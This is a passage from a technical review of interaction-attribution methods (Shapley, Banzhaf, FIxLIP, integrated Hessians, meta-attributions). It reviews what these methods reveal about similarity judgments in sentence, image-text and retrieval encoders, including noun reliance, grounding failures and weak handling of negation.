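Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, interpret this as how much the presence of i changes the contribution of j. In the earlier coffee example, "good" matches "bad" only if "not" is also visible. The same pair can thus have a positive effect in one context and a negative one in another.

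The Shapley interaction index averages Δ over all contexts with these weights, where d is the number of tokens and |T| the size of the context:

I(i, j) = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼv(T)

The factorials give every context size the same total weight. With four tokens, for example, two remain besides i and j. The context with neither of these two visible gets a weight of 1/3, the two contexts with one visible get 1/6 each, and the context with both visible gets 1/3.

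The weighted Banzhaf interaction index uses a biased coin instead. For every other token, the coin decides whether it is visible, with probability p, and the index is the average of Δ over all outcomes:

I_p(i, j) = Σ_T p^|T| (1 − p)^(d − 2 − |T|) · Δᵢⱼv(T)

With p = 0.5, all contexts count equally, so each of the four contexts in the small example gets a weight of 1/4. With p = 0.7, the context with both other tokens visible gets 0.49 and the one with neither visible gets 0.09.

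In an input of realistic length, p largely determines how many tokens stay visible. With 226 tokens and p = 0.5, about 95 percent of the weight falls on contexts that keep between 97 and 127 of the 224 tokens outside the pair. With p = 0.7, the weight centres on contexts that keep about 157. Shapley weights are spread evenly over all context sizes, so a tenth of the weight goes to contexts that hide at least nine tenths of the tokens. Baniecki and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf version partly because heavily masked images become unrecognizable and heavily masked captions ambiguous, and a p above 0.5 gives such inputs less influence.

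### What happens to effects of three tokens

For single features, four natural conditions uniquely determine the Shapley value. According to Tsai and colleagues, the same conditions extended to pairs do not determine a unique answer, which is why several "Shapley interactions" exist. The original index also lacks completeness, meaning that its values need not add up to the total change in score. In the two-player example, the single values of 0.375 and 0.325 already add up to the whole rise of 0.7 from the empty score, so adding the pair value of 0.55 gives 1.25.

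One remedy, the Shapley–Taylor index, assigns each token only the effect it has when all other tokens are hidden, and divides the effects of larger groups among their pairs. Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, uses regression to fit a constant, a value for each token and a value for each pair. The constant plus the values of the visible tokens and pairs should come as close as possible to the score of every coalition, and must match it exactly when nothing is visible and when everything is. FIxLIP, by Baniecki and colleagues, also uses regression, but with the coin-toss weights and without requiring an exact match in those two cases.

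The choice matters when three tokens act together. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 only if "not", "good" and "bad" are all visible, and stays at 0 otherwise. The methods then give these values:

| | Each pair | Each single token | Constant | Sum with all visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
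| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.49 | 0.343 | 0.973 |

No token in this example has any effect on its own, but the regressions give each one a negative value to compensate for pair values that are too high when only two tokens are visible. A negative single effect therefore doesn't prove that the word by itself lowers the score. The drawback of the Banzhaf weights, also visible in the table, is that the values need not add up to the score. With p = 0.7, the sum is close to the true score when most tokens are visible, but the constant is far from the true score of an empty input.

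### FIxLIP step by step

Baniecki and colleagues designed FIxLIP for CLIP and its successors. To hide a patch, they set its pixel values to zero after normalisation. To hide a word, they exclude it from the attention layers, while the markers for the start and end of the text always stay. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Draw a number of random masks for the image and, separately, for the caption. Each token is visible with probability p, independently of the others.
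2. Run the image encoder once on each masked image and the text encoder once on each masked caption.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every masked image with every masked caption.
4. Find the constant, single effects and pair effects that best predict these scores, by weighted least squares. The weights need no extra work, because masks with a higher probability turn up more often in the sample.

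The third step reduces the number of encoder runs. With 1,448 masked images and 1,448 masked captions, pairing every image with every caption gives about 2.1 million scores from 2,896 encoder runs. Drawing a new pair of masks for each score would take about 2.1 million runs of each encoder. The shortcut doesn't work for a cross-encoder, because it reads both inputs together. It also depends on the coin-toss weights, which allow the image and caption masks to be drawn independently. It is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split in this way.

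In tests with SigLIP-2, a newer relative of CLIP, the shortcut made model inference over 20 times faster and the whole procedure, which also includes drawing masks and fitting the regression, about 5 times faster. Scores that share a masked image or caption are less informative than independent ones. Baniecki and colleagues prove that reusing masks causes no systematic error in the estimate of how well an explanation fits, but it can increase the random error. With 1,448 masks on each side, the estimate is as precise as one from between 724 and 2.1 million independent scores, depending on the input.

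### Too many pairs

The regression has to estimate many values. An image with 14 by 14 patches and a caption of 30 tokens together have 226 tokens, which form 226 × 225 / 2 = 25,425 pairs. Only 5,880 of these link a patch to a word, while 19,110 link two patches and 435 link two words.

Pairs within one input can affect the similarity score even in a simple encoder. If an encoder only added up its token vectors, the cosine would still divide by the length of the summed vector, which depends on all the tokens together. For this reason, a second mention of the same object may add little to the score. If the regression had no terms for such pairs, it would have to assign their effects to other terms.

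Baniecki and colleagues use two filters for models with this many patches. One keeps only the pairs that link a patch to a word. The other computes a first-order attribution, keeps the 72 tokens with the largest absolute values, and estimates the 2,556 pairs among them. With 196 patches and 30 words, their rule for dividing the 72 places between patches and words keeps 62 patches and 10 words. This second filter can drop a word that has large pair effects, because a word that raises the score with one patch and lowers it equally with another can have a first-order value near zero. A CLIP version with larger patches has only 49 of them, so the same caption gives 3,081 pairs and the model needs no filter.

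The result is a network with a value on each token and each link between tokens. In one example, the picture showed an elephant with a small bird. The word "elephant" had positive links to all the patches that showed the elephant, and the words "white" and "bird" had positive links to the one patch with the bird. However, the effect of "bird" on its own was negative, so hiding the word could have raised the score even though it was matched to the correct patch.

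### Applying an attribution method twice

Another route to pair effects is to explain the explanation. If a first-order method gives feature i a value, this value is itself a function of the whole input, so one can apply the method again and ask how much feature j contributed to it. Janizek and colleagues did this with integrated gradients and called the result integrated Hessians. For two different features, with a reference input r, it is

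Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(r + αβ(x − r))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

These values are complete, because the second application divides up exactly what the first one produced. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) treat the method as an operator that, like a derivative, can be applied any number of times. They show that the order of the two features makes no difference, and that a model without interactions gets pair values of zero. They also fitted a model to 500 samples generated from the formula 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈ plus noise. The model's second-order attributions matched the formula on which inputs interact.

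The sizes of the values are less reliable. For example, if f = x₁ + x₁·x₂², with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero, the score is 2 + 18 = 20. Of this, x₁ contributes 2 by itself, and x₂ contributes nothing by itself because f is zero whenever x₁ is zero. The remaining 18 comes from the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

Integrated gradients assign a third of the interaction of 18 to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, because x₂ enters squared. The attributions are therefore 2 + 6 = 8 for x₁ and 12 for x₂. The second application divides the 6 and the 12 in the same proportions. The 6 becomes 2 for x₁ itself and 4 for the pair, and the 12 becomes 4 for the pair and 8 for x₂ itself. Integrated Hessians thus assign 8 to x₂ alone, where the true value is zero, and only 8 of the 18 to the pair.

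This is leakage, which means that the method credits an interaction to single features. The second application varies x₁ again while explaining the attribution of x₁, so it assigns part of that attribution to x₁ itself. Janizek and colleagues describe Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of a feature after subtracting its interactions with all others, but in this example that description is wrong for both features.

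For a simple product a·b, integrated Hessians assign a quarter of the score to a, a quarter to b and only half to the pair. This affects similarity models because a dot product is a sum of such products. Integrated Jacobians avoid the problem by moving each input along its own path, so that all of a·b goes to the pair. They also don't need second derivatives of an encoder, which are zero almost everywhere in ReLU networks. To use integrated Hessians on such networks, Janizek and colleagues first replace the ReLU units with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining.

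Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a fix that combines both approaches. It measures the single and pair effects directly from masked inputs, subtracts them from the model's output, and applies integrated Hessians only to the rest, which involves three or more features. In the example, this gives the correct values of 2, 0 and 18. But it relies on inputs with only one or two features present, which are the least natural inputs for text or images.

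### Meta-attributions

In May 2026, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, proposed a way to avoid leakage that works with any first-order method whose attributions one can recompute on masked inputs. Their idea is to keep token i visible throughout. The payoff of the game is now the attribution of i instead of the model's score, and the players are all the other tokens. The meta-attribution of j to i is the Shapley value of j in this game:

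φ(j → i) = Σ_T w(T) · [ attrᵢ(T ∪ {i, j}) − attrᵢ(T ∪ {i}) ]

Here attrᵢ is the attribution of i with only the listed tokens visible, and w(T) is the Shapley weight for a game of d − 1 players. Token i's own effect is its attribution when all other tokens are hidden. This effect and the other tokens' contributions add up to the original attribution of i.

Applied to f = x₁ + x₁·x₂² with the same numbers, the methods compare as follows:

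| | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂ → x₁ | x₁ → x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Shapley values applied twice | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Meta-attribution of integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Meta-attribution of gradient times input | 2 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 56 |

All three meta-attributions recover the single effects of 2 and 0. With integrated gradients, they also depend on which input is added. Adding x₂ raises the attribution of x₁ from 2 to 8, and adding x₁ raises the attribution of x₂ from 0 to 12. These changes measure different effects, so they need not be equal.

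The effect of one token on another's attribution can have the opposite sign from the reverse effect. Baniecki and colleagues trained a transformer with 760 parameters to add and subtract integers, and explained it with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. In a sum that subtracted −5, the minus sign raised the attribution of −5 by 5.38, which makes sense because subtracting a negative number increases the result. The presence of −5 lowered the attribution of the minus sign by 1.95.

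The asymmetry behind such an arrow depends on how the chosen first-order method divides credit, not on a direction of cause and effect inside the model. With Shapley values as the first-order method, the two directions are always equal for the same model. Other weaknesses of the first-order method carry over too. Gradient times input overstates the total in this example as 56, and its meta-attributions also add up to 56.

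For image and caption models, the 2026 paper uses a hybrid method that masks words but not the photograph. It computes a gradient-based heat map for every subset of the caption's words, then gives each word a Shapley value at each image patch. A five-token caption has 32 subsets and so needs 32 heat maps. For the short captions tested, the method took about as much computation as the first-order methods. The image encoder always receives the whole photograph, so masking can create unnatural inputs only on the text side. Baniecki and colleagues did not study the opposite direction, from patches to words.

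The game can also be used to study pairs of words. For a picture with the words "hot", "dog" and "eating", one can estimate how "hot" and "dog" jointly change the attribution of a patch. This approximates an effect of three tokens (two words and a patch), which a matrix of patches and words cannot show.

### Masking compared with gradients

The main advantage of masking is that it treats the model as a black box, so it works for dual encoders, cross-encoders, and commercial models whose weights are secret. It requires no choice of layer or number of integration steps, and it directly measures how the model's output changes when a word is removed.

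One disadvantage of masking is that the model has to score inputs unlike anything in its training data. In one FIxLIP example, masking reduced the caption to "a man — a child smiling at a — in a —" and removed the faces of the man and the child from the photograph. The model gave this pair a lower similarity than a pair with everything masked. That may be because of how the model uses faces, or only because of how it reacts to fragments, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

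One can hide a word by excluding it from the attention layers, deleting it (which shifts the positions of the words after it), or replacing it with a special token. Baniecki and colleagues point out that each scheme defines a different game, so its scores mean something different. When they compared three schemes for hiding caption words, their accuracy measure changed by at most 0.05. The choice therefore seems to matter little for CLIP captions, but they did not test longer texts. Gradient methods require a similar choice of reference input, which often differs between studies. Zero after normalisation is an average colour, whereas the CLIP study with integrated Jacobians used a black image. Two explanations may therefore differ because of the reference rather than the method.

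Masking also compares only the presence and absence of each feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate this with x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 2. Shapley values divide the score equally because removing either feature reduces it to zero. Integrated gradients follow the function along a path from the baseline to the input and give 100/101 of the score to x₁. The equal split is more useful for deleting words, but it doesn't show how sensitive the model is to small changes in each feature.

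The computing time depends on the type of model and the access one has to it. In a test by Janizek and colleagues on a small network with 500 input features, estimating all Shapley interactions for 1,000 examples would have taken about 1,000 hours, even with only 200 random samples per estimate. Integrated Hessians were slower than the other methods when there were few features but scaled better, because the number of model runs the other methods needed grows with the square of the number of features.

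The comparison is closer for dual encoders. The 2.1 million scores in the FIxLIP example take 2,896 forward passes, while integrated Jacobians with 50 steps take 76,800 backward passes. Gradient methods can also run out of memory. This happened on captions of more than 24 tokens when Baniecki and colleagues ran the published code for integrated Jacobians on the CLIP version with 196 patches. An outside auditor can save forward passes by reusing embeddings only if the service returns them. If it returns only scores, the auditor needs a separate call for each combination of masks, or 2.1 million calls in this example.

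Masking again requires a lot of compute when documents are long, since two texts of 500 tokens together contain 499,500 pairs of tokens. One solution is to mask whole sentences instead. A ten-sentence document has 1,024 possible masks, so 2,048 encoder runs are enough to score all 1,048,576 combinations of masks for two such documents. The averages over contexts can then be computed exactly, without sampling, but they measure effects between sentences rather than words.

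## What drives similarity judgments in text and image encoders?

Sentence encoders compare texts mainly by matching their content words, especially nouns. Image encoders such as CLIP match the objects named in a caption with the image regions that show them. Both also make matches that a person would discount, such as between two markers without content, or between a word and printed letters that happen to contain it. Almost all of these findings come from small encoders, most of them several years old. Evidence on current embedding models comes mainly from tests that compare whole similarity scores.

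### Nouns, verbs and separators

Möller and colleagues studied the attributions of S-MPNet, their best sentence encoder, on sentence pairs from the STS benchmark. They averaged token attributions to get word attributions and labelled each word's part of speech automatically. They then counted the part-of-speech combinations among the strongest 10, 25 and 50 percent of attributions and found that nouns and verbs appeared most often.

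Vasileiou and Eberle reached a similar result with BiLRP on all 1,379 test pairs of the same benchmark. They compared two versions of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with SBERT, a version trained on sentence similarity. One of the two embeds a text as the vector of a marker at its start, and the other averages all token vectors. They added up the relevance of all token pairs for each combination of parts of speech.

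| Model | Rank correlation with human ratings | Strongest positive interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, start marker | 20.3 | noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–separator |
| BERT, average | 47.3 | separator–separator, noun–noun, noun–verb |
| SBERT | 84.7 | noun–noun, noun–separator, noun–verb |

The separator is a marker that BERT adds at the end of every text. It has no content of its own, but the match between the two texts' separators contributed most to similarity in the averaged version of BERT. Every pair of texts contains this match, so it does little to distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones. The match was much weaker in SBERT, which gave more relevance to verb–verb and noun–adjective pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that one can largely predict similarity from a small set of such interactions, and describe similarity as a "bag of interactions".

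The weakest and strongest models in the table have the same three leading interactions, so this kind of profile reveals little about how good an encoder is. Two models can both rely on nouns while only one matches the right nouns.

The totals also favour common parts of speech, because sentences contain more nouns than interjections. When Vasileiou and Eberle averaged the relevance per token pair instead of summing it, rare combinations ranked highest. These included "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no" in SBERT, while "nope" interacted strongly with a slash in the start-marker version of BERT.

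An experiment that did not use attribution methods gives better evidence that nouns themselves matter. Opitz and colleagues report that Nikolaev and Padó (2023) constructed sentences with controlled vocabulary and grammar and compared the similarity scores that encoders gave them. Sharing noun participants raised similarity more than sharing a predicate, long modifiers or adverbial phrases. Such an encoder is likely to give a high score to two sentences about the same people and things even if they describe different events.

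### How much of the score the strongest matches explain

Readers usually see only the strongest matches, because a full matrix is hard to take in. Möller and colleagues used 1,000 test pairs to measure how much of the score such a selection covers. They ranked each matrix's token pairs by absolute value and added up the values from the top. The top 5 percent summed to 77 percent of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points.

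With a spread this large, the average is of little help for any single pair of sentences. One standard deviation below the average is −56 percent of the score, and one above is 210 percent. The total can overshoot or become negative because many cells are negative. At layer 11 of S-MPNet, 38 percent of all attributions were below zero, which allows mismatches to offset matches. (At the output layer, 95 percent were positive.)

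Suppose a model gives a pair of ten-token sentences a similarity score of 0.6. Their matrix has 100 cells, so the top 5 percent is five cells. These might add up to 0.9, while the other 95, many of them slightly negative, add up to -0.3. In another pair with the same score, the top five might add up to 0.2, with the remaining 0.4 spread over the other 95. Both lists of five could look equally convincing, for instance if each links nouns with related meanings, but the first overstates the score and the second accounts for only a third of it.

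Möller and colleagues needed at least 78 percent of all token pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 percent of the score, and 92 percent to bring it below 2 percent. In the example, that is 78 and 92 of the 100 cells. A short list of matches can thus show that the model linked "coffee" with "coffee", but not that this link explains the score. Displaying the sum of the omitted cells next to the list would at least show how much is missing.

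Part of the spread may come from the measure, which divides by the score and so turns a small gap into a large percentage when the score is close to zero. The strongest matches may therefore be more informative for clearly similar sentences than the figure of 133 suggests. They would then be least informative for low scores, where a user may want to know why two texts did not match.

### Across languages and in biomedical texts

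The other two corpus studies by Vasileiou and Eberle looked at cases where encoders do poorly. One used machine translations of the STS benchmark to compare multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages, with separate BERT models for English, German, Russian and Chinese. None had been trained on sentence similarity. When both sentences were in the same language, the rank correlation with human ratings was between 47.3 and 58.5. When one sentence was in English and the other in translation, the multilingual model's correlation fell to between 24.8 and 35.5.

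BiLRP explanations indicate that matches between two nouns or two verbs contributed less when an English sentence was paired with a German one than when both were English, so the model often failed to connect a word with its translation. In purely German pairs, a considerable part of the relevance came from matches between determiners, such as "eine" ("a") with "eine". Much of this relevance also disappeared in mixed pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that the determiners matter because German ones also express quantity. A simpler explanation is that the model matches identical tokens, and an English and a German sentence share few of them. This would fit their broader finding that encoders without similarity training often give high relevance to pairs of identical tokens.

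Individual matrices from this study show other weak matches. The model linked "train" with "waiting" and "clothing" with "shirt", and scored sentence pairs with such matches higher than people did. Conflicts had little weight by comparison, with negative interactions between parts of speech staying below 0.1 while the strongest positive one reached 0.8.

The other study used BIOSSES, a set of 100 pairs of biomedical sentences rated by five experts. It compared SBERT and the averaged version of BERT with SGPT, a 125-million-parameter model built on an open relative of GPT-3. SGPT's scores had the highest correlation with the experts' ratings, at 69.6, compared with 66.7 for SBERT and 54.6 for BERT. All three models were more accurate on pairs the experts considered similar than on dissimilar ones.

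Vasileiou and Eberle then listed the five most relevant token pairs among the quarter of sentence pairs with the highest predicted similarity, and did the same for the lowest quarter. For high similarity, SBERT and BERT mostly matched a word with itself or a close variant, as in "leukemia" with "leukemia" or "cancer" with "cancers". The list for SGPT contained names of molecules that regulate genes, as in the pair "miR-223" and "regulates". For low similarity, SBERT still matched "tumor" with "cancer". This kind of word matching fails when two sentences use the same vocabulary to report different findings, because the shared words keep the score high.

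Vasileiou and Eberle take the lists as a sign that SGPT is better at matching specialist vocabulary. The evidence is thin, since each list has five entries from about 25 sentence pairs. SGPT's list also pairs "regulated" with "of" and "miR-126" with "reports", which are hard to attribute to biomedical knowledge.

### From caption words to image regions

Matches are easier to check for images, because people have drawn boxes around the objects in many photographs. Moeller and colleagues used about 3,500 image–caption pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 8,000 from Flickr30k. For each object named in a caption, they computed which image patches its word interacted with, then measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside the object's box. This share indicates grounding, which is how well the model connects a word with the thing it names.

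All the models have nearly the same architecture, but their results varied with their training data. The table shows the median share for COCO, in percent, before and after fine-tuning on other COCO images.

| Model or training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 |
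| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 |

The fine-tuning used only images and captions, without bounding boxes, so learning which caption belongs to which image was enough to improve the match between words and regions. The improvement also shows that pretraining on very large web collections had left gaps. Before fine-tuning, the LAION model did not find the clock in one photograph and gave a surfboard in another a negative attribution, but it found both afterwards.

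The average share also varied widely between objects. In the LAION model before fine-tuning, it was 0.92 for sheep but only 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and mobile phones and baseball bats near the bottom. These numbers probably exaggerate how much the model's knowledge varies, because sheep and elephants tend to fill more of a picture than phones and baseball bats. Even if attribution were spread evenly over a photograph, a box that covered half of it would receive a share of 0.5. Box size can't explain the gains from fine-tuning, though, which were largest for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks.

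Moeller and colleagues also tested whether the model distinguishes between objects in the same image. They selected COCO images with at least two different objects, each of which appeared once. The attribution between an object's name and its own bounding box was positive in 97.1 percent of cases. The attribution between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6 percent of cases, and in 70.1 percent after fine-tuning. A mismatch therefore often lowers the similarity score. But in about a third of cases, a mismatch, such as the word "dog" with a region showing a cat, did not lower the score and could even raise it.

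A further test changed the caption instead of the image, replacing one object in a correct caption with a plausible but wrong one, as if "a cat on a chair" became "a dog on a chair". For 100 pairs that the researchers had written and checked by hand, the similarity score fell in 95.2 percent of cases, and the attribution between the replaced word and the object's box fell equally often. With captions generated from templates, the score fell in 89.1 percent of cases but the attribution in only 74.1 percent. In at least 15 percent of these pairs, therefore, the score fell although the attribution did not, so the drop must have come from elsewhere in the image or caption, or from the reference terms. A lower score for a wrong caption does not prove that the model checked the right part of the picture.

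Baniecki and colleagues compared CLIP with SigLIP-2 on images made of four pictures, each paired with a text naming up to four objects. They measured what share of the total interaction strength had the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative elsewhere. For models with large patches, the share was 0.81 to 0.85 for CLIP and 0.89 to 0.90 for SigLIP-2. For the largest version of SigLIP-2, it was only 0.84 to 0.85 when the text named several objects and 0.80 when it named one. The larger model may separate objects less cleanly, or explanations based on masking may be less accurate for larger models, which is how Baniecki and colleagues interpret their results.

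### Shared scenes and shared letters

To find out why grounding fails, Moeller and colleagues collected the COCO objects for which less than a fifth of the positive attribution fell inside the object's bounding box. They sorted about 200 of these cases by hand for each of three models. About half of the failures in each model came from scenes in which certain objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. Other failures involved partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, attributions that spilled only slightly over the edge of the box, or the model mistaking one object for another.

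The training task probably explains this. A model can choose the right caption for a photograph of a tennis match without distinguishing the racket's region from the court's, because captions that mention one tend to fit images that contain both. Moeller and colleagues suspect that contrastive training may do too little to teach the model this distinction. They propose adding training examples that separate such objects, for instance synthetic images.

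The choice of layer may account for part of the effect. The study used the second-to-last hidden layer, where the vector at a court patch may already contain information about the racket. In the 200 cases, attribution often falls outside the object in familiar scenes, but these cases can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Encoders can also match a caption to an image by shared letters. In an example from Baniecki and colleagues, the word "doll" in a caption interacted most strongly with an image patch that reads "dollar". The model had matched "doll" with the first four letters of the printed word, which raised the similarity of an image and a caption that did belong together. Baniecki and colleagues comment that one could call the model right for the wrong reasons. An accuracy test would not have flagged this pair, because the high score was correct. This is a single example, so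 how often such matches happen is unknown.

### Negation

In the examples from earlier sections, a sentence encoder linked "not … good" with "bad", and the word "poorly" lowered a similarity score. Encoders can therefore react to negation, but rarely strongly enough. In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) applied integrated Jacobians to unmodified sentence encoders. They confirmed that these models mostly ignore negation and also found a lexical bias, a tendency to judge texts by their wording.

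Tests of whole scores are consistent with this. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity despite their opposite meanings. The paper attributes this to embedding models learning from the words around each word, since a statement and its denial have nearly the same contexts. As a remedy, it fine-tunes encoders on examples written by a large language model that contrast statements with negated and hedged versions.

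*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested a range of general-purpose embedding models on a sentence about polar bear DNA. Each model scored the sentence's similarity to a paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96, and to a third sentence that tested negation. The paraphrase should have scored much higher, but for most of the models it did not. This is again only one example, though it was tested on many models.

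Such failures may occur because the encoder drops the word "not" from the embedding, or because it keeps the word but gives it too little influence on the score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined this in encoders for images and text by subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. If the encoder dropped the negation, the difference would be close to zero or random. Instead, the difference was 31 percent as long as the embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62, which shows that the encoder had kept the negation.

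The arithmetic of the dot product explains why this has so little effect. If both embeddings have length 1 and differ by a vector of length 0.31, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. For an image with embedding v, the score splits into two parts:

v · g(not X) = v · g(X) + v · (g(not X) − g(X))

The first part is high for images that contain X, but a negated caption should score low for them. To correct this, the second part would have to be strongly negative for those images. In the paper's measurements, the shift's average match was −0.017 with images that contained the concept and 0.008 with images that did not, which is a small difference in the right direction. Ranking images by the shift alone put an image without the concept above one with it in about 70 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. The phrase "not a" produced a more consistent shift than "without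 a", "lacking a" or "no".

If text encoders behave the same way, the matrix for two contradictory sentences would have a few negative cells beside "not" and many larger positive cells for the shared words. A reader who saw only the strongest matches would miss the contradiction.

### Current embedding models

Researchers have tried interaction attribution mainly on older, smaller encoders. The text studies used BERT- or SGPT-sized models with roughly 100 million parameters. Many current embedding models start from large language models and have billions of parameters. No published study appears to have computed attribution matrices for a set of sentences with such a model.

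Computing time is one likely reason. With 768-dimensional embeddings, a BiLRP explanation took Vasileiou and Eberle around two minutes per sentence pair on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, explaining the 1,379 pairs of the STS test set one at a time would take almost two days. Larger models would take longer.

Researchers do have stress tests for these models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which have about 8 and 12 billion parameters. Each test item has a sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that reuses most of the words but changes the meaning. For example, "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" is paraphrased as "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor replaces "inside" with "outside".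 The model passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. An encoder that ordered the three distances at random would pass a third of the time.

Both embedding models were nearly perfect on 5,000 items from a dataset where the distractor names a different person or thing, such as "Andrew Durante" instead of "Justin Fleming". They did much worse on SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 caption texts with subtler changes. On that set, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as open pizza boxes becoming closed ones, or a relation, such as inside becoming outside. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that models trained for similarity tend to rely on the easiest signal available, which is often a difference in the things named.

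This resembles the earlier finding that nouns dominate in small sentence encoders, and suggests that larger models have the same weakness in a milder form. But a stress test can't show how the error arises. The model may treat "open" and "closed" as a match because both words describe the state of a box. Or the conflict between them may lower the similarity score, but by less than the other shared words raise it. Attribution matrices could distinguish these cases, which may need different remedies.

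Rizwan and colleagues also tested BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality that matches the token vectors of two texts. They gave it real summaries and texts that reused much of the wording but did not summarize anything. In 64 percent of cases, the false summary scored at least as high as the real one. This happened in 20 percent of cases with BARTScore, which relies on the probability a language model assigns to a text.

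Numbers are another weak point. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared the similarity scores that 24 embedding models give pairs of quantities with the difference in value and with the number of edits needed to turn one written form into the other. For instance, 999 grams and 1,000 grams are almost equal but share no digits. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity followed the written form more closely than the value. The Qwen3 models were among those with a fair correlation between similarity and written form. A search for a dose or a price could therefore return a number that is written similarly but has a very different value.

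Standard benchmarks can hide such problems. *Position* (2025), which argues that embeddings should capture implied meaning, compared leading models with a simple baseline that uses only which tokens a text contains. The models had a large advantage on the usual benchmarks, but it almost vanished on tasks where the meaning is implied.

Liu and Shu's comparison of Reddit comments showed that text length also affects the scores of some encoders, but the attribution studies did not examine length. If a long text scores higher against every input, even an empty one, that advantage would appear in the reference terms and not in the matrix.

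## Why does a retriever rank one document above another?

A retriever is a model that scores each document in a collection against a query, and a search system shows the documents in order of score. Explaining why one document ranks above another therefore means explaining the difference between their scores. The words that add most to the higher document's score may not explain that difference, because they can add just as much to the other document's score.

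### Attributing the gap between two scores

Integrated Jacobians split the score of a query q and a document d into an attribution matrix and the reference terms. For two documents, subtracting one split from the other gives

f(q, d₁) − f(q, d₂) = ΣA¹ − ΣA² + f(r, d₁) − f(r, d₂)

Here ΣA¹ and ΣA² are the sums of the two matrices, and r is the reference input for the query. The other two reference terms, f(q, r′) and f(r, r′), cancel if both documents use the same reference r′. They may not cancel completely if r′ is a row of padding tokens as long as the document, because r′ then changes with the document's length. The difference f(r, d₁) − f(r, d₂), which is one document's advantage over the other with an empty query, does not cancel.

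The two matrices have different columns, because the documents contain different words, so one cannot subtract them cell by cell. Their rows, however, stand for the same query tokens. Adding up each row gives a token's total contribution to each document, and one can subtract these totals. Suppose the query is "insulin dose", document 1 is a dosing guide, document 2 is a history of insulin, and the reference terms are zero:

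| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| dose | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |

Document 1 ranks above document 2 because of the word "dose", even though "insulin" makes up most of document 1's score. "Insulin" contributes even more to document 2's score, so it counts against document 1 in the ranking. Someone who looked only at an explanation of document 1's score would wrongly credit "insulin" for its rank.

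The answer also depends on the document chosen for comparison. "Insulin" would probably be the deciding word in a comparison with a document about aspirin doses. Someone who wants to know why a document missed the first page of results should compare it with the lowest-ranked document on that page.

Small errors matter more for the gap between two documents' scores than for either score alone. An average error of 0.005, as at layer 9 of S-MPNet, is negligible for a score of 0.8. But if the two scores differ by only 0.01, the errors in the documents' matrices could together be as large as the gap.

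The same caution applies to words that seem unimportant. Opitz and colleagues applied integrated Jacobians to a small retriever trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web-search queries and passages. For each query and its correct passage, they added up each passage word's attributions. For stop words, such as "the" and "of", 97.6 percent of these totals were within 0.05 of zero, while the totals for content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. They conclude that the model has learned to ignore stop words. That is a fair description of a single score, but thirty stop words with 0.005 each would add up to 0.15, more than the whole gap in the insulin example. They did not examine whether such small amounts cancel between two competing passages.

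### Late interaction

Some retrievers make their matches visible by design. ColBERT, the best-known example, keeps one vector for every token instead of merging them into a single embedding. It compares each query token with all document tokens, takes the best match and adds up these maxima:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ

This is known as late interaction, because the two texts meet only after the encoders have finished. For the query "insulin dose" and the document "inject ten units insulin", the dot products might be:

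| | inject | ten | units | insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.9** |
| dose | 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.7** | 0.3 |

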